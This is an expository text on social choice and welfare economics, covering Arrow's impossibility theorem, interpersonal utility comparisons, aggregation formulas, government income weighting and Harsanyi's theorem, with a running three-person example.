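James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a standard of individual rationality to groups, which cannot be rational because they have no minds. Arrow's later defence of the social ordering condition was more practical: the group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it, as it does when the policy introduced last wins. But Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a weaker condition achieves this, one that requires strict social preference to be transitive but not ties.

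That again allows the rule that ranks two options as equal unless everyone agrees, which failed earlier only because its ties are not transitive. Sen showed in 1969 that the weaker condition is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, but he did not find the resulting rule attractive. The rule treats A, B and C as equally good choices for the group. In a large population, where one person's objection is enough to produce a tie, it would hardly ever rank one policy above another.

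There are no better rules of this kind. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969, Gibbard (2014) proved that every rule meeting the remaining conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy". The name recalls the old Polish parliament, where any member could block a decision. Under such a rule, there is a fixed set of people, the oligarchs, and society strictly prefers x to y if they all do, but is indifferent if they disagree about x and y.

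Three people can form seven such oligarchies. An oligarchy of one is an ordinary dictatorship. If Ann and Ben are the oligarchs, society ranks B above C and C above D, because they both do, and ties A with everything, because Ann puts it first and Ben puts it last. Cal's opposing view about B and C has no effect. Treating people equally requires making all of them oligarchs, which gives the unanimity rule again. That rule differs from the incomplete Pareto ranking only in declaring ties between the pairs that the Pareto ranking leaves unranked.

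### Giving up independence

Scholars now doubt independence more than any of Arrow's other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as surprising how little anyone has said to justify it since Arrow published the theorem. Arrow's best-known argument concerned a candidate who dies after the ballots are in. He wrote that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But in that example the options change while everyone's preferences stay the same, whereas his condition is about changes in preferences. He later argued that nobody can observe preferences about options that are not feasible. This may justify ignoring Abraham Lincoln when comparing George W. Bush with Al Gore in the American election of 2000, but it does not justify ignoring Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, and Arrow's condition excludes information about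 both.

In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) distinguishes independence from fixity. Independence, in his sense, means that the group's choice does not depend on preferences about unavailable options. Fixity means that a single social ranking settles every choice, whatever options are available. The Borda count can have either property but not both. Suppose D turns out to be unavailable. If we recount the points using only A, B and C, preferences about D have no effect, but C loses its lead, so the ranking is not fixed. If we keep the original totals, the ranking is fixed, but C wins because of preferences about D. Gibbard argues that Arrow's case for independence undermines the case for fixity.

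There are also positive reasons to consider other options when ranking two of them. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Ben has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on how each would like the state in which they swap baskets. If we move an apple and an orange from Ben to Ann, she will be in favour and he will be against, whatever their tastes. But the move might create envy if they are content with their present baskets, and remove it if Ann envies Ben. Independence requires the same verdict in both cases, because Ann's and Ben's preferences about the move are the same. Marc Fleurbaey, who devised the example, recommends a weaker condition that lets the social ranking of x and y depend both on how people rank x and y and on which options each person considers exactly as good as x or as y.

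These arguments show that information about other options can be relevant, but a rule can still use that information badly. Under the Borda count, adding any option to the list can change the social ranking, even if the option is a useless copy of B. Independence prevents this, and it also makes it unnecessary to ask people about options that nobody is considering. Anyone who drops independence has to justify the list of options as carefully as the formula.

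### Grades instead of rankings

People could also give more than a ranking by grading each option, as teachers grade essays. Here is a set of grades that fits the three rankings, with each policy's median, or middle, grade.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cal | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | terrible | acceptable | acceptable |
| B | good | excellent | poor | good |
| C | poor | acceptable | excellent | acceptable |
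| D | terrible | poor | good | poor |

Ranking the policies by their medians puts B first, A and C level, and D last. This method cannot produce a cycle, and removing D does not change the order of the others, because each policy's median depends only on its own grades. With an odd number of people, at least three, the method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades instead of rankings. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have developed it into a fuller voting system they call majority judgment. In a 2012 interview, Arrow conceded that his theorem did not cover letting voters call candidates good or bad.

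The method assumes that people mean the same thing by the same grade. If Ann is stricter and calls B only acceptable, she still ranks the policies A, B, C, D, but the median for B falls and A, B and C tie. Balinski and Laraki therefore require voters to share a "common language" of grades. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's standards may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a close variant of Arrow's theorem applies. So grades help only if Ann's "good" is comparable with Ben's, which is a modest comparison between people. Utility numbers can carry more information than grades, but comparing them between people is harder.

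### Misreporting

All of this assumes that people report their rankings honestly, and they may have reasons not to. Under the Borda count C beats B by 6 points to 5, but Ann prefers B. If she claims to rank the policies B, A, D, C, then B gets 6 points and C gets 5. Borda is said to have replied to such complaints that his scheme was only for honest people. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a rule always picks one winner from people's reported rankings, and at least three options can win, then either it is a dictatorship or somebody, in some profile, can get a better result by misreporting. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that the worry is exaggerated. In his models, strategic voters choose the option with the highest total utility more often than sincere voters do, because broadly supported options attract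 most of the strategic votes. This defence assumes that we can add utilities across people. He also concludes that a method can satisfy a condition such as independence when people vote sincerely but violate it when they do not, which is a more serious problem for judging methods by their formal properties.

### Does the theorem apply to Bergson and Samuelson?

Economists in the 1950s had another reason to care about the theorem, because the Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function was also supposed to need only individual rankings and an evaluator's ethics. According to *The Death of Welfare Economics*, a history of the controversy, Arrow maintained from the start that his result had devastating consequences for that function.

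Little argued in 1952 that Arrow's conditions were too demanding. If people's tastes change, we may want a new social ranking, but he saw no reason why it should bear any particular relation to the old one. Samuelson noted that three people can rank three options in 2,197 ways, and that Bergson's evaluator needs only the set of rankings people actually hold. Arrow's independence condition restricts how social rankings can differ between sets of individual rankings, so it does not apply if the evaluator considers only one set.

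Sen and Arrow both replied that the two camps really differ over whether the rankings for different profiles have to be coordinated, and Fleurbaey and Mongin make the same point. Samuelson had said that the one profile could be any of the 2,197, so he was in effect offering a ranking for each.

In the 1970s several economists tried to answer Samuelson on his own terms, with theorems about a single profile. Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng published one in 1976, as did Robert Parks, and Robert Pollak published a cleaner version in 1979. They replaced independence with neutrality: if everyone ranks x against y in the same way as they rank z against w, society must do so too. They also assumed that the profile is varied enough to contain every possible pattern of preferences over three options. Four policies are far too few for this, but the many ways of dividing a stock of goods may be enough.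 Together with weak Pareto, these assumptions imply that there is one person whose strict preferences society always follows. Kemp and Ng concluded that no reasonable function of Bergson's type could rest on individual orderings.

The proof for two people is very short. Neutrality makes all conflicts between Ann and Ben alike, so either Ann wins them all, Ben wins them all, or they all tie. An example discussed by David Mayston, a British economist, rules out ties. Suppose Ann ranks four options x, z, w, y and Ben ranks them w, y, x, z. They disagree about x and y and about z and w, so both pairs would tie. But both people prefer w to y and x to z, so society must too. Since x and y tie, w must then rank above z, which contradicts the tie between z and w.

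Mayston saw nothing wrong with ranking w above z while tying x with y. Ann puts z just above w, whereas Ben puts w above z with two other options between them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the choice between w and z matters more to Ben. Neutrality rules out using this evidence, even though it comes entirely from the two rankings.

Samuelson argued against neutrality with an example about dividing 100 chocolates. Suppose Ann has all of them and Ben has none, and the evaluator thinks it would be better to give Ben one. Ann opposes the transfer and Ben favors it. They would take the same sides over giving Ben all 100, so neutrality requires the evaluator to approve that too. Hardly anyone who thinks about distribution would accept this. In the running example, neutrality would forbid the ranking B, C, A, D, because Ben and Cal oppose Ann in the same way over A and C as over A and D.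 The evaluator could rank A above both C and D or below both, but not between them.

The critics could also argue that Bergson and Samuelson were already committed to neutrality because they used only individual rankings and accepted the Pareto principle. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that this does not follow, using their own formula for dividing goods, which scores an allocation by the smallest of the fractions at which people value their bundles. The formula satisfies weak Pareto and Pareto indifference and has no dictator. But it violates neutrality, because a small transfer to the person with the lowest fraction can raise the score while a large one lowers it. Parks mistakenly held the evaluator's formula fixed while changing the utility numbers, whereas Bergson and Samuelson adjusted the formula to match. Kemp and Ng eventually had to assume independence to derive neutrality, and they defended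 that assumption as extremely reasonable.

Fleurbaey and Mongin therefore conclude that Arrow's theorem and its single-profile relatives left welfare economics untouched. They don't think Samuelson defended it well. He went on praising independence as a condition for voting long after he had rejected neutrality, and he didn't say clearly until 1987 that he and Bergson would violate independence. Pollak had already noticed that neutrality is implausible in politics too. It implies that if some jurors have enough votes to choose the foreman over the others' opposition, they can also convict the defendant.

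The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same conclusion about the theorem. Unrestricted domain is out of place if an evaluator considers only one profile, and independence is out of place if the evaluator considers many without coordinating them. This is a good answer for an adviser who knows what people want and is prepared to defend one ranking. It is less useful to someone who must announce a procedure before the preferences are known, because that person needs a rule for finding the ranking for each profile. The smallest-fraction formula provides such a rule, but its comparisons depend on a reference stock. If the stock changes from mostly bread to mostly wine, the fractions measure people's bundles mainly against wine instead, so the same bundles may get different fractions and a different person may come out worst off.

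## Comparing people's gains and losses, and choosing a formula

If the group votes between A and C, Ben and Cal outvote Ann and C wins. But in a move from A to C, Ann would lose 9 units of utility, while Ben would gain 3 and Cal 2. If a unit means the same for all three, Ben and Cal together gain less than Ann loses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that a vote between two options maximises total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake. Ann would then have 9 votes against Ben and Cal's 5, and A would win.

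A social welfare functional is a rule that gives a social ranking of states for each profile of utility functions, where person i's function assigns a number Uᵢ(x) to every state x. Sen introduced the idea in 1970 to allow information that Arrow had excluded. Utility here means how well off a person is, though some of the methods below measure it by how fully the person gets what they prefer.

Here are three simple functionals applied to the four policies.

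| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 4 | 17 | 48 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 2 | 15 | 84 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 72 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 2 |

Option A has the highest sum, B has the highest product, and C has the highest level for the worst-off person. The builder has to check whether the numbers contain enough information to use any of these formulas before arguing about which is fairest.

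### What survives a change of scale

Suppose we halve all of Ann's numbers. Her ranking and the proportions between her gains stay the same, but the totals become 11, 12, 11.5 and 9, so B now has the highest total. Suppose instead that we keep Ann's original numbers and add 10 to each of Ben's. The products become 528, 204, 252 and 130, so A now has the highest product.

Whether this matters depends on what the numbers mean. If the old and new numbers describe the same facts about Ann and Ben, the change in the social ranking comes only from the notation. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Economists call a social ranking invariant if it is the same for any two profiles that differ only by a permitted rescaling. The more rescalings the builder permits, the less information the ranking can use.

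The table below lists the main cases. The letters a and b are constants, a is positive, and a subscript means the constant may differ between people. The last column lists rules that respect the case and also meet Arrow's other conditions, restated for utilities. No rule meets all the conditions in the first two rows, but a dictatorship meets all except non-dictatorship.

| What the numbers show | Permitted rescaling | A statement that survives | Formulas available |
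|---|---|---|---|
| Order only, no comparison between people | Any increasing function, separately for each person | Ann is better off in B than in C | Dictatorship only |
| Relative size of each person's own gains, no comparison between people | aᵢU + bᵢ | Ann's gain from B to A is six times her gain from D to C | Dictatorship only |
| Order, with comparable levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Ben in A is worse off than Cal in B | Lowest level, leximin |
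| Comparable gains | aU + bᵢ | From A to B, Ben gains as much as Ann loses | Sum |
| Comparable levels and gains | aU + b | Both of the last two | Sum, lowest level, leximin, and mixtures such as the sum plus the lowest level |
| The same, with a meaningful zero | aU | Ann in A is twelve times as well off as Ben | All of these, plus the product and other prioritarian sums (for positive utilities) |

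Leximin extends the worst-off rule by adding tie-breaks, and prioritarian sums give extra weight to people who are badly off.

The sum and the worst-off rule need different kinds of comparison between people, and neither kind includes the other. Adding 10 to Ben's numbers raises every total by 10, so the sum still picks A. But the lowest levels become 4, 2, 3 and 2, so the worst-off rule switches from C to A. If we instead take the square root of everyone's original numbers, all twelve keep their order and the worst-off rule still picks C, but the sum switches to B, by about 6.51 to 6.46. So someone who can say who is worse off than whom, but not by how much, can use the worst-off rule but not the sum.

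Suppose, more crudely, that the only comparison we can make between people is whether each is above or below some line, such as a poverty line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a head-count rule for this case, which prefers the state with fewer people below the line and breaks ties by one fixed person's preferences. With the line at 3, the rule picks C, the only policy that leaves nobody below. The rule ignores how far below the line anyone is, so lifting one person just over it counts for more than greatly helping someone destitute who stays under it.

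### Why strength of preference is not enough

A common reaction to Arrow's theorem is that rankings omit how strongly people feel. Economists can infer this from people's choices between gambles. If Ann is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of D, her utilities should satisfy U(B) = 0.4 × U(A) + 0.6 × U(D). Her utilities of 12 for A, 6 for B and 2 for D do, since 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. Numbers that show the relative size of a person's gains in this way are called cardinal utilities.

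Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when utilities are cardinal but cannot be compared between people. Independence, restated for utilities, allows the social ranking of A and B to depend only on people's utilities for A and B. In one example, Ann's utilities are 12 and 6. If they were instead 6,006 and 6, she would seem to care a thousand times as much. But dividing both numbers by 1,000 and adding 5.994 gives 12 and 6 again. This rescaling is permitted, so the social ranking of A and B must be the same in both cases. Similar rescaling turns any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order, so only the order of each person's utilities can affect the ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies as before.

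We can tell that Ann's preference for A over B is strong only by comparing it with another preference. Anyone who wants to use strength of preference therefore has to either give up independence, so that we can look at Ann's preference between C and D, or allow comparisons between people, so that we can look at Ben's preference between A and B.

### Robbins and Harsanyi

Robbins explained in his 1938 article why he denied that such comparisons are objective. He recalled a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's principles because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he saw no way to prove him wrong by scientific methods, and he concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption.

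This argument is stronger as a case against claiming precision than as a case against comparing people at all. Hardly anyone doubts that a person under torture is worse off than a person with a mild headache. Sen suggested in 1970 that we work with a range of possible scales and accept any ranking that holds on all of them. Suppose that one of Ann's units is worth k of Ben's or Cal's, where k is between a half and one. The totals are then 12k + 5 for A, 6k + 9 for B, 3k + 10 for C and 2k + 8 for D. B beats C whenever k is above a third, and D comes last throughout the range. A beats B only if k is above two thirds, and beats C only if k is above five ninths, so those two pairs remain unsettled. Even this rough comparison settles four of the six pairs, whereas unanimity settled one.

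John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, proposed a way to make the comparison itself. You imagine being Ann in state A, with her circumstances and also her tastes, and ask whether you would prefer that to being Ben in state B with his. Your ranking of such positions compares levels, and your choices between gambles over them compare gains. Harsanyi expected well-informed observers to reach the same answers, because the same psychological laws govern everyone. If Ann had Ben's biology and upbringing, she would want what Ben wants. (His theorem about adding utilities is a separate argument, which starts from choices under risk.)

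The philosopher John Broome objected in 1993 that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Even if Ben's upbringing would give anyone Ben's tastes, Ann's own upbringing shapes whether she would rather live Ben's life or Cal's, and somebody with a different upbringing may answer differently. A scholar might prefer the life of a miserable scholar to that of a contented gambler, but this preference reflects the scholar's ideals and may be weak evidence of who is better off. Other critics doubt that the exchange makes sense, because if you took on Ben's body, tastes and memories, it is unclear what would remain of you to be well or badly off.

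Harsanyi's exercise is still useful because it requires the observer to consider what each life is like for the person living it, but the result remains the observer's judgement rather than a measurement.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

A mechanical alternative is to score each person's worst option 0, their best option 1, and the others proportionally in between. Ann's numbers run from 2 to 12, so B, at 6, becomes (6 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.4.

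| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| D | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.08 |

The sum now picks C. The scaling cancels the effect of halving Ann's original numbers or adding 10 to Ben's, so neither changes the result. The method needs only cardinal utilities, and it is appealing because it seems to give everyone an equal say.

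Sen's theorem implies that this method must break one of Arrow's conditions, and it breaks independence. If we remove D, Ann's worst option is C, which falls from 0.1 to 0. Then A and C tie at 1.5, with B at 1.33. C's lead therefore depended on D, which all three people rank below C, much as it did under the Borda count. The builder could avoid this by scaling over every conceivable state instead of only the available ones, but then someone would have to describe the best and worst lives Ann could have.

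Giving everyone a range of the same length can also be a poor way to treat people equally. Suppose three people are choosing a meal and one dish would kill Cal, who is allergic to it. His range runs from death to a pleasant dinner, while Ann's runs from fish to chicken, yet the scaling makes the two ranges equally long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two problems that remain even when the range covers whole lives. One is expensive tastes, since a person who needs champagne to be content will score low even on a comfortable income. The other is adaptive preferences, since a person who has learned to expect little will score high even with almost nothing.

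### Measuring satisfaction, or something else

Surveys provide numbers on a common scale. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on judging public projects, uses a unit called the WELLBY, which is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Analysts look for statistical relationships between people's satisfaction and their circumstances, rather than asking them how much something has affected their lives. Such studies find, for example, that unemployed people are less happy than people in work, and that their lower income explains only part of the difference.

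Adding WELLBYs assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone and at every part of the scale, but people may use the scale differently, and the steps may not be equal. Answers of 1 and 9 add up to 10, while answers of 4 and 5 add up to 9. But if real satisfaction rises with the square root of the reported number, so that steps near the bottom are larger, the totals are 4 and about 4.2, and the order reverses. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that comparisons of average happiness between groups can often be reversed in this way. Adaptation is another problem, since very poor people may, as Sen has long argued, report contentment because they have had to come to terms with their situation.

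Because of such doubts, some writers compare what people have or can do instead of how they feel. Rawls used primary goods, such as income and liberties. Income is easy to check, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such measures as less morally troublesome than comparing satisfied desires. But two people with the same income can be in very different circumstances if one needs a wheelchair and a carer. Choosing a measure therefore partly means deciding which differences between people should matter.

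### Four formulas

Suppose that the builder has settled on some numbers and is willing to compare them. Four rules have attracted most of the attention.

- The utilitarian rule ranks states by the sum U₁ + … + Uₙ.
- A prioritarian rule ranks them by g(U₁) + … + g(Uₙ), where g rises more and more slowly, as the square root does. A gain therefore counts for more if the person receiving it is worse off.
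- Leximin compares the worst-off people in the two states. If they are equally well off, it compares the second worst off, and so on.
- The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, ranks states by the product (U₁ − d₁) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ), where dᵢ is person i's utility in some fallback state. The products in the first table take every fallback as 0.

They give different results in an example of the kind Sen used against utilitarianism in 1973. Ann and Ben are to share £100. Ann's utility is the square root of her money. Ben has a disability and gets half as much utility as Ann would from the same amount.

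| Rule | Ann's money | Ben's money | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | £80 | £20 | 8.94 | 2.24 |
| Prioritarian, with g the square root | £61 | £39 | 7.83 | 3.11 |
| Nash, with fallbacks of 0 | £50 | £50 | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| Leximin | £20 | £80 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The utilitarian rule gives Ben less because he is disabled, since a pound does more for Ann until she has four times as much as he does. Many people find this hard to accept, especially as Ben would be worse off than Ann even with equal shares. Leximin compensates him fully. But if his disability left him with only a tenth of Ann's utility from any amount, leximin would give him £99 of the £100, leaving both with a utility of about 1. The Nash rule splits the money equally in either case, because halving all of Ben's utilities halves every product and does not change the ranking. The rule therefore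 needs no common unit of utility, but it also cannot take his disability into account.

### Conditions that separate them

Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who has which utility, so 12, 1 and 4 for Ann, Ben and Cal is as good as 1, 12 and 4. The utilitarian rule, leximin and prioritarian rules all satisfy it, but the Nash rule does so only if the fallbacks are equal. The first three also satisfy strong Pareto, as does the Nash rule if everyone is above their fallback. Strong Pareto is the reason to prefer leximin to the plain worst-off rule. In the earlier variant of C, the three people have 2, 4 and 6, and under D they have 2, 3 and 5. The worst-off rule ranks these equally, whereas leximin goes on to compare 4 with 3 and ranks C higher.

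Under the Pigou–Dalton condition, named after Pigou and his fellow British economist Hugh Dalton, transferring utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same and their positions aren't reversed. Moving 3 units from Ann to Ben under policy A changes the utilities from 12, 1 and 4 to 9, 4 and 4. The sum stays at 17, so the utilitarian rule ranks the two outcomes equally and fails the condition. The product rises from 48 to 144 and the lowest level from 1 to 4. Pigou and Dalton were thinking of transfers of income, which a utilitarian usually welcomes because a pound normally adds more utility to a poor person than to a rich one. Utility figures already account for that difference, so someone who still sees a transfer of utility as an improvement cares about how utility is distributed.

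Separability requires that people who are equally well off in two states have no influence on how those states are ranked. All four rules satisfy it, but many others do not. One that fails adds twice the lowest utility to the sum of utilities. Suppose Ann has 3 and Ben has 9 in state x, while Ann has 5 and Ben has 6 in state y. If Cal has 1 in both states, x scores 15 and y scores 14. If he has 10 in both, x scores 28 and y scores 31. The ranking therefore depends on Cal's utility, even though it is the same in both states. This seems like a defect if the issue is a parking dispute and Cal lives in a distant town, but it seems more reasonable to an egalitarian who cares how Ann's 3 compares with what other people have.

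Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers combined conditions like these in a 1978 theorem. They assumed comparable levels and gains, Arrow's unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability. They also added a mild requirement that somebody who will be best off in any case should not always get his way. The only rules that meet all these conditions are leximin and rules that agree with the utilitarian sum except perhaps when two totals are equal. The theorem therefore seems to exclude every compromise between leximin and utilitarianism.

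Prioritarians avoid the theorem's conclusion by rejecting its assumption that adding the same constant to everyone's utility leaves the ranking unchanged. Prioritarian rankings can change. In the running example, adding 10 to every utility changes the products to 3,388, 3,264, 2,912 and 2,340, and the choice moves from B to A. So a prioritarian has to say what a utility of zero means. It could mean a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, but it is hard to say where such a life falls on a scale of satisfaction.

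The Nash rule has the same problem in another form. Nash devised it in 1950 for bargaining, where the fallback is whatever happens if the parties fail to agree. If D is the fallback, each person gains 1 from C. Under A the gains are 10, −2 and −1, which multiply to 20, but only because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Nash therefore considered only options that leave nobody below the fallback, and C is the only such policy. This makes sense for a negotiation, since Ben and Cal would never agree to A. The rule is doubtful as a standard of justice, because it gives more to a person who can do well without an agreement. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proposed in 1979 to use a state that is terrible for everyone as the fallback. This removes the bargaining advantage, but somebody still has to choose the terrible state.

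### How much priority to give

The builder can also treat the strength of priority as a dial. The British economist Anthony Atkinson introduced the usual formula in 1970 to measure inequality of income. Applied to utilities, which must be positive, it scores a state by

[(U₁^(1−ε) + … + Uₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)).

The parameter ε (epsilon) is 0 or more, and at ε = 1 the score is the nth root of the product of the n people's utilities. The score is the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution.

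| ε | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.67 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 3.33 | A |
| 1 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 4.16 | 3.11 | B |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 4.00 | 2.90 | C |

When ε is 0, the formula ranks states as the sum does, and as ε grows, its ranking approaches that of the worst-off rule. The choice changes from A to B when ε is just under a half, and from B to C when ε is about 1.4.

People rarely have a view about ε itself, but they can consider what it implies. A small gain for person 1 counts (U₂/U₁)^ε times as much as an equal gain for person 2, where U₁ and U₂ are their utilities. Under policy A, Ann has 12 and Ben has 1. If ε is 1, it is worth taking up to 12 tiny units of utility from Ann to give Ben one. If ε is 2, it is worth taking up to 144. Someone who finds 144 absurd and 1 callous has narrowed ε to between 0 and 2, though two thoughtful people could still choose values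 on different sides of 1.4.

### Income weights in government

Governments seldom know anybody's utility, but they often know incomes. If everyone gets utility from income in the same way, and each extra pound adds less than the one before, an analyst can convert money into comparable gains. Current British guidance lets analysts do this in cost-benefit studies. HM Treasury gives the weight for a group as

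(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. A pound counts as £2.46 for a group with half the national median income, and as 41p for a group with twice the median.

In the earlier road example, Ann would pay £900 for the road, while Ben and Cal would need £300 and £400 to put up with it. Without weights, the road has a net benefit of £200 and passes. If Ann belongs to a group with twice the median income and Ben and Cal to groups with half of it, her gain counts as £366 and their combined losses as £1,724, so the road fails. It would fail even if Ann were at the median and the other two were 20 per cent below it. If Ann actually paid them £700, however, they would break even and she would keep £200, so the road would pass with any weights. The Treasury requires analysts who use weights to show the unweighted result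 as well, so ministers can see how the weights affect the result.

The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises, known as the elasticity of the marginal utility of income. It describes how much people benefit from money, and weights based on it are utilitarian. They count a poor person's pound for more because it adds more utility, and give no further priority to the badly off. A prioritarian could add that priority, but would again need to set a zero point for utility, since the standard utility function with an elasticity of 1.3, −y^(−0.3)/0.3 for an income of y, is negative at every income.

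The evidence for the figure is not firm. *Discounting* (2026), HM Treasury's companion guidance on valuing future costs and benefits, cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for the corresponding elasticity of consumption, and uses 1.0. The elasticity affects the discount rate because people in future will probably be richer. The Treasury multiplies it by expected growth of 2 per cent a year and adds 1.5 per cent for impatience and the risk of catastrophe, which gives a rate of 3.5 per cent. With 1.3 the rate would be 4.1 per cent, and a benefit of £1,000 thirty years from now would be worth £300 today instead of £356. So the British government assumes that extra money loses value faster as people get richer when it compares rich and poor people today than when it compares the present with the future. The estimate of 1.3, by Richard Layard and colleagues, comes from surveys of happiness and life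 satisfaction, so the doubts about those surveys apply to income weights too.

The choice of elasticity can change the decision in the running example. Suppose the numbers for Ann, Ben and Cal were incomes in tens of thousands of pounds. A utilitarian who converted them into utility with an elasticity of 1.0 or 1.3 would choose B, and one who used 1.5 would choose C.

American guidance has moved in the opposite direction, away from income weights. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing rules. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) lists income weights among the new options that this version gave agencies. The formula was the same as the British one, with an exponent of 1.4. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost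 analysis is practical and effective* (2025) dates the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, to 2024. President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, issued in January 2025, directed the office to withdraw the revision. The office did so in February and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. That version appears to have remained in force since. Under it, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, but it contains no formula for weighting them.

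In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, Viscusi objects that weighting property losses by income would cause large inefficiencies, and that weighting risks to life would protect people unequally. The second objection depends on how much people will pay for safety. Suppose they pay in proportion to income. Someone with half the median income then pays half as much as a person at the median to avoid the same risk, but the weight of 2.64 raises the value of that person's safety to 1.32 times the median person's. For someone with twice the median income, the weighted value is 0.76 times the median person's. The weights protect people equally only if willingness to pay rises with income at exactly the rate at which the weights fall, which Viscusi considers contrary to the evidence.

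Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made a more general case in 1994 for leaving redistribution to taxes. A government that distorts its rules to help the poor weakens the incentive to earn just as a tax would, and its rules are also less efficient. It could instead adopt the most efficient rules and transfer money to the poor. This argument is persuasive when the transfer takes place, but otherwise it relies on hypothetical payments, as Kaldor's test did.

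An unweighted analysis is of little use for rules meant to transfer money. If a rule moves £100 from a household with twice the median income to one with half the median, the unweighted loss and gain cancel. With the British weights, the transfer has a net benefit of about £206. In an article excerpted by Speck (2026) in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the analysis required in Washington sets aside the transfers that motivate such rules. They would exempt tax and transfer rules from this requirement and have analysts ask whether the transfers are worth the cost of complying with the rules.

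## Ranking options whose outcomes are uncertain

Suppose a fifth policy, G, is equally likely to turn out like A or like B. Ann's utility will be 12 or 6, Ben's 1 or 7, and Cal's 4 or 2, so their expected utilities (probability-weighted averages) are 9, 4 and 3. A builder can score G by scoring A and B separately and averaging the two scores, or by averaging each person's utilities first and applying the formula to 9, 4 and 3. For the sum, both methods give 16. For the product, the first gives (48 + 84)/2 = 66 and the second gives 9 × 4 × 3 = 108. Policy C has a product of 72, so G is worse than C by the first method and better by the second.

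### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem by Harsanyi explains why the sum avoids this conflict. Bergson's social welfare function could take any form that suited the evaluator's values. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) used choices under risk to narrow the possibilities. His theorem is about prospects, which are options with a definite probability for each possible outcome, and it makes three assumptions.

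- Each person ranks prospects by expected utility, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
- The social ranking also follows expected utility. Each outcome has a social utility U₀, and the social value of a prospect is the average of U₀, weighted by probability.
- The ex ante Pareto principle holds. This is the Pareto principle applied to prospects as people value them before they know the outcome.

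Together these imply that

U₀ = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where the a's are fixed weights and b is a constant that does not affect the ranking. The proof has three main steps.

1. If two prospects give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them. By Pareto indifference, they are socially equally good. The social value of a prospect therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities.
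2. Take any two prospects and toss a coin to choose between them. Each person's expected utility from the toss is halfway between their expected utilities from the two prospects. The social ranking follows expected utility too, so the social value of the toss is also halfway. The same reasoning works for any other odds.
3. Social value therefore changes at a constant rate as we move in a straight line from one list of expected utilities to another. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, behaves like this.

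Strong Pareto then makes every weight positive, provided that for each person there is some pair of prospects that only this person cares about.

The theorem excludes the product, the worst-off rule and prioritarian sums if they use these utilities. Anyone who wants to keep one of those formulas has to give up either ex ante Pareto or the assumption that the social ranking follows expected utility.

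### What the weighted sum leaves open

The theorem does not determine the weights. A has the highest total if the weights are equal, B if Ann's weight is a half and the others' are 1, and C if Cal's weight is 4 and the others' are 1, with 31 against 29 for A. Only D can never have the highest total, because everyone prefers C to D. Choices between gambles do not fix the unit of anyone's utility, so choosing the weights means comparing Ann's gains with Ben's and Cal's, and the theorem provides no way to do that.

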